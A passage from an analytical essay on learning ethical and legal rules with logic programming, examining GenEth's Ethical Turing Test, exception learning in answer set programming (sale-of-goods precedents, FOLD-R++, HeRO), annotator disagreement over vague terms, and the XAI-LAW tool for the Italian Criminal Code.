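GenEth relearns the principle from scratch after each case. It starts by assuming that all actions are equally preferable, then raises the lower bounds on the difference between two actions' scores for each duty until no negative example satisfies them. If a positive example no longer satisfies them either, it adds another clause. With a single duty scored −1 or +1, the positive example has a difference of 2 and the negative one −2, so a bound of −1 is enough to separate them. But that bound also accepts a difference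 of 0, so the principle would prefer an action that does no better than the alternative. The bound rises to 1 only after someone enters a tie as a negative example. Anderson and Anderson therefore call the verdicts on untested cases provisional.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, derived a principle for when an automated control should take over from a driver, and it shows how much can depend on a missing case. Six cases produced five clauses, one of which makes taking control preferable whenever doing so would better keep the car in its lane, whatever else happens. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child and the automated control would steer back. The lane clause favours taking over and the clause about harm to persons favours leaving the driver alone, so the principle in effect produces a tie. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything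 a driving system should do and that more would refine the principle. Adding a case with a child in the road would probably fix this fault, but someone would have to think of that case first.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth by comparing its answers to a set of dilemmas with those of five ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 judgements, or about 88 per cent.

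One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent.

Seventeen of the 28 questions were also training cases. GenEth's principles were built to fit those cases, so for them the test measures whether other ethicists agree with the training verdicts. Only the other 11 questions test prediction. Two of those were in the driving domain, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay.

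Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, which they take as evidence of a consensus. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so six questions drew two dissents each. The project's ethicist, who helped to train the system, never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six. The majority on those questions depended on the project's own ethicist, which makes it weak evidence of a consensus.

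Refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx, was the most disputed domain. Susan Leigh Anderson explained in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), that they had started with it because it was a type "where the ethics is clear". The Andersons suggest that the overall score would improve if the questions emphasised the relevant ethical features more. It probably would, but the ethicists would then be answering questions that already contained much of GenEth's own analysis.

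The test also compares only verdicts. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that a behavioural test is good enough to establish that an artificial intelligence acts morally. Even if that is right, a principle can give the accepted answer on 28 questions and still contain a clause that no ethicist would endorse, such as the one that puts the lane before the child. Ethicists could test the principle more directly by reading its clauses and looking for cases where they give the wrong answer.

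### What the ethicists supply

As in the chatbot studies, people make many of the moral judgements before learning starts. They choose the duties, or confirm those that GenEth proposes, and this choice is open to dispute. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed artificial agent may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means bringing about enough expected welfare rather than as much as possible.

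People also assign the integers, and changing one can reverse the verdict. In the case of the facial growth, the doctor believes that the refusal comes from depression, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy. If the doctor believed that the decision was fully autonomous, the score would be +2, and MedEthEx would recommend accepting the refusal. Anderson and colleagues define a fully autonomous decision as one made with sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from pressures such as lack of money, pain or irrational fear. MedEthEx's interface leads the user through a series of questions to a score, but the user still has to judge what is sufficient.

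The size of the integers matters too. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because they found that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is the right action, and it is better by 2 on harm and on benefit and worse by 2 on autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again is better by 4 on harm and on benefit and worse by only 3 on autonomy. Under fixed weights, the argument for trying again should therefore be stronger in the antibiotic case, but there the worker should accept the refusal. However, this result depends on a scale that gives a fully autonomous refusal only one point more than a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 of the principle's verdicts.

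The training cases are also selected for expert agreement. Anderson and colleagues accept that the system can learn only as far as experts agree, and they chose medical ethics partly because its specialists agree more than those in other fields. Anderson and Anderson (2015) go further in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* and hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. This is a sensible safety policy, but it removes most of Hart's penumbra from the data, so the learner gets no evidence of how professionals settle disputed cases. It also doesn't learn to recognise them. MedEthEx's clauses favour at least one action for every combination of integers, so it still answers a case that divides ethicists unless a person holds the case back.

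The Andersons reply that the gap will matter less than it seems. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how people ought to treat one another, and that machines will mostly work in limited domains such as eldercare or assisted driving. The test results fit this reply, since there was less dispute in the three domains they consider better suited to autonomous systems. But there were so few questions that those domains may simply have had easier ones.

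Susan Leigh Anderson had long held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, because even ethicists disagree about them. By 2021 she had made an exception for driverless cars, which she expected to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She thought people might accept the cars if the public decided what they should do when someone may die and the designers adopted the majority view. Such a vote would supply verdicts to learn from in cases where experts disagree.

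Professional codes, however, mainly govern how people treat clients, patients and the public, and the Andersons themselves expect less agreement about such conduct. Their ethicists disagreed most about the treatment dilemma, which concerns what a human health worker should do.

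## Learning exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions

The Andersons' driving principle has no exception for a driver who leaves the lane to avoid a child, because nobody had entered such a case. Most professional rules need exceptions of this kind, and some exceptions have their own exceptions. Several learning methods keep a rule and its exceptions in separate clauses, so a new case can add an exception without changing the rule. Most of these methods rely on a special kind of "not".

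### A rule with one exception

The architects' disclosure rule needs an exception for the architect who shouts a warning about a falling balcony:

violation(X) ← public(X), paid(X), undisclosed(X), not emergency(X)

Here "not" is negation as failure, so emergency(X) counts as false until the recorded facts and rules prove it. The television statement about the stadium counts as a violation because nothing on record proves an emergency. The shouted warning would also count as a violation until somebody recorded that it was an emergency. Negation as failure suits defeasible rules because it lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion, which classical logic never does.

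Answer set programming (ASP) gives such rules an exact meaning. Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe how to test whether a set of statements is an answer set. One guesses which statements are true, deletes every rule that has a condition "not p" where p is in the guess, and removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The guess is an answer set if it is the smallest set of statements that satisfies the resulting rules. For the stadium, the answer set contains the three recorded facts and the violation. The rule stays because "emergency" is not in the set, and the violation then follows from the facts.

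A program can have several answer sets or none. The rules "disclose unless confidentiality prevails" and "confidentiality prevails unless one discloses" have two answer sets, one for each duty. The designer of a learner must then choose whether the examples have to hold in every answer set or only in one. The learned rules discussed below contain no such loops, so each program has exactly one answer set. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling legal decisions, prefers ASP to the older language Prolog partly because ASP handles exceptions better.

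ASP learners, like the one behind the chatbot, narrow a rule only when a case contradicts it. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to a recent ASP learner, shows this with the rule that birds fly. The learner adds an exception because of a single penguin that must not fly, and drops the exception if the user deletes the penguin.

A penguin is an exception to the rule that birds fly. The equivalent for a rule against misconduct is an acceptable act that the rule would condemn. Disciplinary records probably contain few such acts, since hardly anyone would report an architect for shouting a warning. Trainers who want to include these exceptions may have to invent cases.

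### The care robot and the missing record

In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) used XHAIL to teach such rules to Hal, an imagined robot in a care home where many residents are diabetic. Carla, a resident, says that another resident, Dave, has insulin, and she wants Hal to take some for her. Hal consults Robin, his ethical teacher, who asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic. If Dave is, taking his insulin would harm him.

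The program receives six short records, three of them labelled "unethical". In those three, the person has insulin and the record does not mention whether he or she is diabetic. In the other three, the record includes the fact "notdiabetic". The program learns this rule, in which V1 is a person and V2 a time:

unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) ← not notdiabetic(V1, V2), person(V1), time(V2)

In words, taking insulin from someone is unethical unless the record shows that they don't have diabetes. A missing entry is therefore enough to make the act unethical, and the verdict can change even if the person's health does not. One person in the data has no entry about diabetes at time 1, when taking the insulin is unethical, and an entry of "notdiabetic" at time 5, when it is acceptable. Another person has that entry at time 2, when taking the insulin is acceptable, but not at time 7, when it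 is unethical.

The rule gives Hal the same verdict whether Dave is known to be diabetic or nobody has checked. Presuming the worst is sensible when a mistake could kill somebody, but the rule doesn't allow for asking a question first, as Robin did.

In the study's other example, missing information has the opposite effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dave wants Hal to help him to the bar, and Hal learns that going out is unethical for a resident who is COVID-positive. An untested resident may therefore go. The examples differ because the people who described the cases recorded "notdiabetic" in one and "positiveCovid" in the other. Both choices are defensible, but the designers made them before any learning took place.

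Dyoub and colleagues then describe Sara, who tested positive two days ago and now wants to go to the gym. In their example, Hal refuses to take her. But the printed rule applies only when there is a positive result at the time of the outing, and in the training data a resident who is positive at time 2 may go out at time 3. Unless another rule carries a test result forward, Hal would take Sara to the gym.

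ASP offers a remedy for part of this. Besides "not diabetic", which means that there is no proof, a program can contain "¬diabetic", which is true only if somebody has established it. A designer could then add a rule for the gap between them:

ask(X) ← not diabetic(X), not ¬diabetic(X)

Hal would ask about any resident for whom neither fact is on record.

This would not help in an emergency. Suppose Carla will die within the hour without insulin, and Dave is diabetic but has a month's supply. The learned rule forbids Hal from taking any of it. Robin could label this case acceptable, but the mode declarations allow only one substantive condition, the presence or absence of "notdiabetic". The new case would therefore have the same description as an earlier case with the opposite label, and no permitted rule could fit both. The vocabulary also omits consent, so the rule doesn't stop Hal from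 taking insulin from a non-diabetic resident who refuses to give it up.

### From past judgements to rules and exceptions

In *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, Athakravi, Satoh and colleagues (2015) compute a single set of rules directly from the cases, rather than searching among possible rules as XHAIL does. Each case consists of a set of factors (any recorded yes-or-no features) and one of two judgements. The user also supplies a default judgement, which applies when no factors are present.

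Their example concerns the sale of goods and whether a seller has deprived the buyer of what the buyer was entitled to.

| Case | Recorded factors | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | not deprived (default) |
| 1 | delivered on time | not deprived |
| 2 | delivered on time, damaged | deprived |
| 3 | delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a repair period, repaired in time | not deprived |
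| 4 | delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a repair period | ? |

The method first looks for raw attacks. One case raw-attacks another if it has all the other's factors and at least one more, and the judgements differ. Case 2 raw-attacks cases 0 and 1, and case 3 raw-attacks case 2.

It then keeps only the raw attacks that bear on the default. An attack on the default counts if no smaller case already overturns the default on some of the same factors. An attack on another case counts if it meets the same condition and the attacked case itself attacks something. This leaves case 2's attack on the default and case 3's attack on case 2. The attack on case 1 doesn't count because case 1 agrees with the default and attacks nothing.

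For each remaining attack, the method subtracts the factors of the attacked case from those of the attacker. Athakravi and colleagues call the result an argument. Case 2 overturns the default because of "on time" and "damaged". Case 3 overturns case 2 because of "repairable", "period set" and "repaired in time". Each argument becomes the body of a rule about an abnormal situation, written ab:

notDeprived ← not ab0

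ab0 ← onTime, damaged, not ab1

ab1 ← repairable, periodSet, repairedInTime

The seller has not deprived the buyer unless the goods arrived on time but damaged. There is an exception to this exception if the damage was repairable, the buyer set a period for repair and the repair came in time. Longer chains work the same way. An abstract example with four factors has exceptions nested four deep, but the printed rules for it omit a clause and so give the wrong judgement on one of the six cases.

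The sale-of-goods rules fit their cases, but the first exception oddly requires that the goods arrived on time. Under these rules, a seller who delivers damaged goods late has not deprived the buyer of anything. Case 1 shows that punctual delivery does not count against a seller, but the method had discarded that case. Including a late, damaged delivery in the court record would correct the rule.

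### The fourth case

Case 4 has everything that case 3 has except a repair in time. Athakravi and colleagues ask whether it should follow case 2, whose features it includes, or case 3, which it nearly matches. Under the learned rules, the exception to the exception (ab1) applies only when all three of its conditions are met. Case 4 lacks one, so the judgement is "deprived".

The past cases do not determine the outcome of case 4. Case 3 differs from case 2 in three factors, and any one or combination of them could have saved the seller. That gives seven possible conditions for the exception, all consistent with every decided case. The four that include a repair in time give "deprived" for case 4. The other three ("repairable", "period set" and both together) give "not deprived". The method always picks the strictest condition, so an exception applies only if every factor that distinguished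 the earlier case is present again.

Most people would probably agree with this result if the seller let the period run out. But if the period is still running, "repaired in time" is missing because the seller still has time to make the repair. Negation as failure treats both situations alike, as it did with Dave's diabetes. The strict reading also looks harsh if the seller repairs the goods promptly, before the buyer has thought of setting a period. In that case a different factor on the list is missing, and the verdict is again "deprived".

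Athakravi and colleagues prove that their rules compute what they intend. A past case is active for a new case if the new case has all its factors and no active case attacks it. The predicted judgement is the default exactly when the default case is active. Let T be the learned rules, c the factors of a new case, and A the answer set of T together with c. The correctness theorem is:

the default judgement is in A if and only if it is the predicted judgement for c

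The theorem guarantees that the readable rules and the comparison of cases always give the same prediction. There is exactly one prediction for every combination of the listed factors. The theorem does not show that the prediction matches what a court would decide, and Athakravi and colleagues' evaluation measures only how long the programs take to run.

The method also assumes that cases with identical factors never receive different judgements. Suppose a second court finds for the seller on the facts of case 2. The new case agrees with the default and attacks nothing, so the rules would stay the same and contradict the second court's ruling without warning. Athakravi and colleagues leave inconsistent cases to future work. Later learners such as ILASP can tolerate some contradictory rulings.

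### Cases as arguments

Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) compares cases in much the same way but does not turn them into rules. In *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, Čyras, Satoh and Toni treat each past case as an argument that can attack others. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor it lacks. The program accepts all arguments that nothing attacks, then those they defend, and so on. If it ends up accepting the default case, the new case gets the default outcome.

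The two definitions of attack agree wherever an attack can affect the default, so AA-CBR gives the same answer on case 4. This is because, as Čyras and colleagues prove, a new case with exactly one nearest past case takes that case's outcome, whatever the default. A past case is nearest if the new case has all its factors and doesn't have all the factors of any larger past case. Case 2 is the only nearest case to case 4. Case 3 shares four factors with case 4, twice as many as case 2 does, but it isn't nearest because case 4 lacks its fifth factor.

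Other systems for legal reasoning define similarity differently. In the standard Čyras and colleagues describe, the best precedent is the one "most on point", which shares the most inclusive set of factors with the new case, even if it also has factors the new case lacks. By that standard, case 3 governs case 4 and the buyer loses. A lawyer for the buyer would reply that the seller in case 3 had actually repaired the goods. Neither definition of similarity determines how far a court may distinguish a precedent in this way.

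When past cases support different outcomes, the default can also, surprisingly, lead to the opposite outcome. Suppose one past case has only factor A and was a violation, another has only factor B and was acceptable, and the new case has both, along with a third factor. If the default is "acceptable", the first case attacks it and nothing counters the attack, so the outcome is "violation". If the default is "violation", the second case attacks it and the outcome is "acceptable". Čyras and colleagues explain that the burden of proof falls on whoever defends the default. A disciplinary committee using this method would therefore convict on these two precedents if it presumed innocence and acquit if it presumed guilt.

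AA-CBR's explanations are more helpful than its handling of such conflicts. Each one is a dispute between a proponent of the default and an opponent. In one example, Bob wants to rent out a small room with its own bathroom for £800 to £900 a month. The proponent assumes that the price is fair. The opponent cites a small room that went for less, and the proponent replies with a small room whose private bathroom made up for its size. In another, Alice cannot justify a rent above £900. The dispute ends with a similar room that had high-speed internet, so she learns that installing it would change the outcome. For case 4, the dispute would end with case 3 and the missing repair, and a reader could then check whether the repair had failed or was not yet due.

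### Ranking rules instead of nesting them

Johnston and Governatori's *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (2003) proposed learning exceptions as ranked rules. In defeasible logic, a stronger rule prevails over a weaker one when they conflict. The logic also includes defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish its opposite.

An example from criminal law has four rules of increasing strength. The weakest presumes innocence, and the next infers guilt from evidence. The third is a defeater, which blocks the inference to guilt when there is no motive. The strongest infers innocence from an alibi. If there is evidence and an alibi, the defendant is innocent. If there is evidence but no motive, the defeater blocks the inference to guilt, but the rule inferring guilt from evidence still outranks the presumption of innocence, so the theory gives no verdict.

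Such a theory can leave a case undecided, as the last of the four tests requires, and this can be learned from data. Johnston and Governatori assume, like Athakravi and colleagues, that identical cases have identical outcomes, but they also suggest how to handle cases that break this assumption. The user can delete the conflicting cases, follow the most recent one, or replace them with a single case labelled "no conclusion". The last option records that judges disagreed. However, it marks only facts on which verdicts have already conflicted, so it does not mark new kinds of cases.

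Finding the smallest theory that fits a set of cases is computationally intractable in general, so the program HeRO looks for a small one. It starts with no rules. At each step it considers possible rules at each position in the ranking and adds the one with the highest gain, which is the number of cases the rule corrects minus the number it makes wrong.

On 125 Japanese credit applications, HeRO reproduced 90 per cent of the decisions with 8 rules and 97 per cent with 16. DefGen, an earlier program that builds defeasible rules from statistical associations, reproduced 87 per cent with 46 rules and 84 per cent with 55. Johnston and Governatori define accuracy as the share of a dataset's records that a theory reproduces, so these results are for the easiest of the four tests.

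They also used artificial data that the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon had created about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Six conditions determine who is entitled, and each record also contains 52 irrelevant features. HeRO's rule was to pay everyone, with five exceptions, and it scored 99.8 per cent. Bench-Capon's best neural network had scored 99.25 per cent.

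Even so, the rules omit the condition that the claimant paid contributions in four of the last five years, as Johnston and Governatori acknowledge. They also set the minimum age at 60 for everyone, although men in the scheme qualify at 65. As printed, one exception refuses claimants who visit a nearby in-patient, whereas the scheme pays them. That is probably a mislabelled feature, since a real reversal would have lowered accuracy much more. On a second dataset, which Bench-Capon designed so that each condition matters by itself, HeRO's score fell to 82 per cent and the networks' to 77 per cent.

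After a small change to the program, HeRO produced a different theory that also scored 99.8 per cent. This one refuses everyone by default, with an exception for spouses who meet the conditions on residence, age and capital, and an exception to that exception for the in-patients. If nothing is on record about a claimant, the first theory pays and the second refuses. The data don't favour either theory, so whoever runs the program has to decide who bears the risk of missing information.

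### Exceptions or mistakes?

A single odd verdict may reveal an exception or a trainer's mistake. Athakravi and colleagues' method turns every odd verdict that is relevant to the default into a rule. Learners for large datasets cannot do this because they would end up with a rule for every error.

Programs in the FOLD family look for patterns among the cases that don't fit a rule. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) describes a recent one. The program starts with the rule that everything belongs to the target class, then repeatedly adds the condition that best separates positive from negative examples. When no further condition helps, or few enough negative examples remain, it swaps the two groups, so that the wrongly covered examples become the positive ones, and calls itself to learn a rule for them. That rule is an exception to the first, and another swap can produce an exception to the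 exception.

Their illustration of the earlier FOLD-R has two birds that fly, a cat and a penguin. The condition "bird" excludes the cat but still covers the penguin. After the swap, the program has one example to explain, the penguin, and two to avoid:

fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab0(X)

ab0(X) ← penguin(X)

A setting called the exception ratio controls when FOLD-R++ stops refining the default and starts learning exceptions. On a census dataset about income, training took about ten minutes and produced hundreds of rules with a ratio of 0, but took about ten seconds and produced 13 rules with a ratio of 0.5. Wang and Gupta report that FOLD-R++ performs about as well as XGBoost, a widely used statistical learner whose models are hard for people to read. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) presents a successor whose rule sets stay small however large the dataset is. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE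 vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) compares the two on eight datasets and finds that FOLD-SE produces fewer rules but is slightly less accurate.

Thirteen rules are few enough for an ethics committee to read, but keeping the list that short is a drawback if rare cases matter. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) explains that FOLD separates exceptions from noise by looking for distinguishable patterns in the negative examples, and that outliers end up under neither the default nor an exception. Ignoring an outlier does almost no harm in a census, but in professional ethics the outlier may be the one architect who had a good reason for what she did. If the record contains no feature that sets her apart, a FOLD program may treat her acquittal as noise. Athakravi and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken verdict can create an exception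 that will then apply to later cases.

### Exceptions nobody has met

A labelled case may be an exception even though its record lacks the feature that explains why, as with Carla's emergency. A person can then add that feature to the record, much as the ethicist did in GenEth's dialogue.

The data contain no evidence of an exception that has never come up. The sale-of-goods rules give a verdict on all 32 combinations of the five factors, although courts had decided only three. They also give a verdict when something outside the five factors matters. Suppose the goods arrive on time and undamaged, but they are stolen and the police seize them the next day. The program registers only a punctual delivery, so it outputs that the seller has not deprived the buyer of anything.

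Some of the unseen combinations differ from past cases only in details available to the program. A learner can at least make an informed guess about these, but even that is hard. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark for language models, presents several small artificial worlds in which a default rule fails, and the model must write one rule that marks the exceptions. In one of the benchmark's three settings, rules that worked in the given worlds often failed in new ones. In the other two, the rules marked more exceptions than necessary, and the excess roughly doubled in new worlds.

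The program does not even have a word for stolen goods. A programmer could write "not ab2" into the default rule and leave ab2 without clauses, as a formal counterpart of Hart's "unless …". Readers of the rule would see that further exceptions may exist. But under negation as failure, an exception without clauses is always false, so the program would decide every case as before.

The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. The user adds the factor "stolen" and one case, judged "deprived", in which the goods were on time but stolen. Recomputing the rules produces the clause ab2 ← onTime, stolen. The program then gives the right answer for the next buyer of stolen goods, but the first buyer gets the right answer only if a person reviews the program's verdict.

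## Vague terms inside the case descriptions

Adding the factor "stolen" supplies a term that the sale-of-goods program lacked, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular delivery was stolen. Somebody also has to decide whether goods count as "damaged" when only the box has a dent. All the learners described so far are given cases in which a person has already made these decisions.

These decisions can be hard, as with the chatbot's condition "exploits emotions". Suppose a salesman tells new parents how fast a fire spreads at night, then offers them a smoke alarm. An ethicist who is unsure whether this exploits their fear could define the term further by saying that a message exploits emotions if it arouses fear out of proportion to the risk. But then she has to judge what is proportionate. Each definition replaces a disputed word with others that people may also dispute, and this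 regress may never end.

Words that look factual can cause the same trouble. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues) cites a Swiss case about a driver who unbuckled a seat belt at a red light and buckled it again. The Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether this happened "while driving", and held that it did.

In practice, the regress stops wherever the people who describe the cases agree, so a designer can choose predicates they are likely to agree on. "The message mentions a danger and recommends a product" is easy to check, but a rule that relied on it would be over-inclusive, because it would condemn the smoke alarm salesman even if he had not exaggerated. It would also be under-inclusive, because it would miss a salesman who plays on a widower's loneliness.

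### Does breaking a term down reduce disagreement?

Some lower-level terms produce much more agreement than others. For *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), law students marked up 200 provisions after more than ten rounds of training. The two who looked for references to other laws reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). The three who looked for powers, meaning clauses that let someone impose duties on others, reached an alpha of only 0.25. Even the definition of "reference" relied on another vague term. The guidelines defined it as a reference to a document that can be considered "law", and one student counted technical standards as law while the other did not.

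A short definition of a vague term may not help people agree on how to apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 posts for hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal views, 0.15 in the group with a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines.

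The guidelines worked because whoever wrote them had already settled the disagreement, and the raters applied that view instead of their own. This is legitimate if a professional body writes the guidelines, since it has the authority to decide what its code means. A research team has no such authority, and a learner trained on its labels will reproduce the team's reading of the code. It may also be impossible to trace that reading afterwards, because raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item (*Let Guidelines Guide You*, 2024).

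Legal cases allow a more direct comparison between a verdict and its parts. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* uses a model that breaks the question of whether the right to a fair trial was violated into a hierarchy of smaller questions. When 27 law students answered 23 of the smaller questions for a large set of cases, kappa was 0.574. When 41 students, not all of them lawyers, predicted whether the court would find a violation, kappa was about 0.25.

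This result may not come from breaking the question down, because the two groups' tasks also differed in other ways. The students who answered the smaller questions read the court's legal reasoning in each judgment, had more training and discussed their work every hour. The others read only the facts. A fairer comparison is within the second group, where 19 students had learned to use the model and 22 had not. Their kappas were 0.258 and 0.236, so knowing the smaller questions made very little difference.

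Mumford and colleagues also recall an early system that predicted outcomes from factors. It was right in over 90 per cent of cases when people supplied the factors, but in fewer than 70 per cent when a program extracted them from the text. The same logic connected factors to outcomes each time, so the drop in accuracy came from deciding which factors were present.

People may also judge a feature differently once a rule depends on it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up four simple codes, including a dress code and a policy on dogs in apartment buildings. Each code prohibited three features, any one of which was a violation. Some participants only recorded whether each feature was present. Others saw the code and judged whether an item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each condition judged every item.

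The recorded features implied violations more often than people found them when they judged directly, which suggests that judging a violation involves more than recording facts and applying the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the fact-recorders what the judgement was for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, did not remove the gap.

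An ILP system would probably mistake a difference in how people use a vague term for an exception to the rule. Suppose a clerk records which dogs are large, and a committee then decides which dogs may stay. Some dogs will be recorded as large but allowed to stay. The program would look for an exception that covers these dogs, although the committee may simply mean something narrower by "large". If the committee also recorded the features, this mismatch would not arise, but its members might choose the features to fit a verdict they had already reached.

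### Snatch theft or robbery?

Instead of making someone settle a vague term in advance, a program can keep several readings of it open. The tool described in *XAI-LAW*, a paper of January 2026, does this for parts of the Italian Criminal Code. The researchers translated the articles into ASP by hand. Their rule for snatch theft, with the names of the predicates in plainer English, is:

snatchTheft(R, V) ← theft(R, V, C), violenceToThing(R, C), not violenceToPerson(R, V)

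R is the offender, V the victim and C the stolen object. If the thief also used violence against the victim, the crime is robbery. When a thief tears away a handbag, the verdict depends on how tightly the bag was attached to the victim's body, presumably because pulling at a tightly attached bag also uses force on the person. The code includes no measure of how tightly something is attached.

In an earlier paper on the project, Dovier, Dreossi and Formisano, in *XAI-LAW Towards a logic programming tool for taking and explaining legal decisions*, handle this with a choice rule:

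1 {adherence(V, C, L) : level(L)} 1 ← unknownAdherence(V, C), subtractedObject(C), victim(V)

The 1 on the left means "at least one" and the 1 on the right means "at most one". So if the adherence is unknown, each answer set contains exactly one level L, and there is one answer set for each level. The program concludes that the crime was robbery where the level is high and snatch theft where it is low. A judge can then see that the verdict depends on this term, while any conclusion that holds in every answer set does not.

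New evidence can rule out some levels. In both papers' example, a photograph shows space between the victim's handbag and waist, and an added constraint forbids any level below 2. This constraint seems backwards. The photograph is evidence against the tightest levels, but the constraint removes the loosest ones, since level 4 stands for a tight fit elsewhere in the papers.

The example also treats vagueness as if it were missing information. A photograph helps if nobody knows how the victim was carrying the bag, but two judges who agree on exactly where the bag was can still disagree about whether it was close enough to the body for robbery. No further evidence would settle that disagreement. A person also has to choose the level at which snatch theft becomes robbery, and once that threshold is in the program, the boundary is sharp again.

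The number of answer sets also doesn't measure how likely a verdict is. If a designer splits "tight" into three levels and leaves "loose" as one, robbery will hold in more answer sets even though the facts haven't changed. *XAI-LAW* sensibly suggests that a conclusion that holds in only one or a few answer sets may need further analysis, but with a vague term the count partly reflects how finely the designer divided the scale.

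One of the project's test cases shows how much the program's answer depends on the case description. In 2019, Italy's Court of Cassation confirmed a robbery verdict against a man who approached elderly victims from behind, held their heads still and took their earrings. The researchers recorded that the victim owned the earrings and that the man snatched and took them. They also assumed an adherence of 4, because earrings are locked to the earlobes. The program correctly derived robbery from this description, which omits the hold on the victim's head. If the man had used the same hold to take a loosely carried bag, a similar description would point to snatch theft.

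### Two courts on neck pain

The regress reappears in the crime of personal injury, which requires that the victim suffered an illness. In 2008, the Court of Cassation classified neck pain as an illness, but in 2022 a court in Bari held that it is merely pain. A person who intentionally causes neck pain is therefore guilty of personal injury under the first ruling but not the second.

Lawyers have maxims for such conflicts: a specific ruling prevails over a general one, a higher authority over a lower one, and a later decision over an earlier one. Here the maxims themselves conflict, since the Court of Cassation is the higher authority but the Bari ruling is later. The researchers therefore kept both rulings and added a rule that reports the problem:

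contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) ← onlyPain(I), illness(I)

When both classifications apply to a condition I, the answer set includes the contradiction, and a person can decide what to do about it. This is more informative than ICILP/R*, which deletes the losing side, or Athakravi and colleagues' method, which can ignore a conflicting judgment without warning. But the rule covers only this conflict, and somebody had to notice the two rulings and write the rule by hand before the program could report the contradiction.

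The tool can also flag a conflict between a ruling and the code. In one case, a court convicted the offender of snatch theft and of causing personal injury. Under the researchers' encoding, an injury implies violence against the person, which makes the crime robbery. The contradiction alone does not show whether the court misapplied the code or the encoded predicate "violence" is broader than the term judges use.

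### What ILASP learned from the judgments

The project uses an ILP system, ILASP, to learn additional rules from past judgments. The researchers did not use it to learn the articles, including those with the vague terms, because they regard statutory rules as fixed. Each judgment becomes an example with three parts: the facts of the case, the conclusions that should follow and the conclusions that should not. ILASP then picks rules from a list of candidates, which somebody writes out in full or ILASP generates from mode declarations.

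| Articles | Judgments | Candidate rules | Source of candidates | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, snatch theft and robbery | about 22 | 11 | written by hand | 0.196 |
| Beatings and personal injury | about 22 | 21 | written by hand | 0.240 |
| Beatings and personal injury | about 22 | 93,996 | generated | 549.576 |
| Article 583 | about 22 | 5,418 | generated | 6.075 |
| Eleven other articles | 70 | 531 | written by hand | 3.005 |

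For beatings and personal injury, generating the candidates increased the time from a quarter of a second to more than nine minutes. For theft and robbery, and for the set of eleven articles, it would have run out of memory. Statutes are so specific that they need many predicates, and the number of possible rules grows very quickly with each added predicate. A person therefore wrote all 11 candidates for the area where the program has to deal with "adherence", so the learner had less freedom there than in any other area.

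The example of a learned rule in *XAI-LAW* is that someone who slaps another person causes damage:

damage(R, V) ← agent(R), agent(V), R ≠ V, slap(R, V)

The same rule appears earlier in the paper as an example of a candidate that a person writes out in full. When people list the candidates this way, ILASP only has to confirm that the judgments support a rule somebody has already thought of. This can still be useful, because "slap" is easier to apply than "damage". The rule is also marked as coming from a judgment, since past judgments in Italy are only guidance. But the rule would count a congratulatory slap on the back as damage, so other rules about intention are needed to prevent a conviction.

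The experiment therefore shows that ILASP can find rules that fit a few dozen encoded judgments, and how long this takes. ILASP did not learn what "adherence" means. The paper also reports no accuracy on judgments held out from learning, so the experiment does not show that the rules can predict new judgments.

Choice rules could even make that harder to learn. ILASP counts a positive example as explained if at least one answer set gives the right conclusions. Suppose the adherence is unknown in two cases with identical facts, and one court found robbery while the other found snatch theft. Each verdict follows from some level of adherence, so the existing program already explains both, and ILASP would not add a rule. It can accommodate the conflicting verdicts, but it would also learn nothing from a hundred more cases described this way, even if they all ended in robbery.

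### Measuring disagreement about the terms themselves

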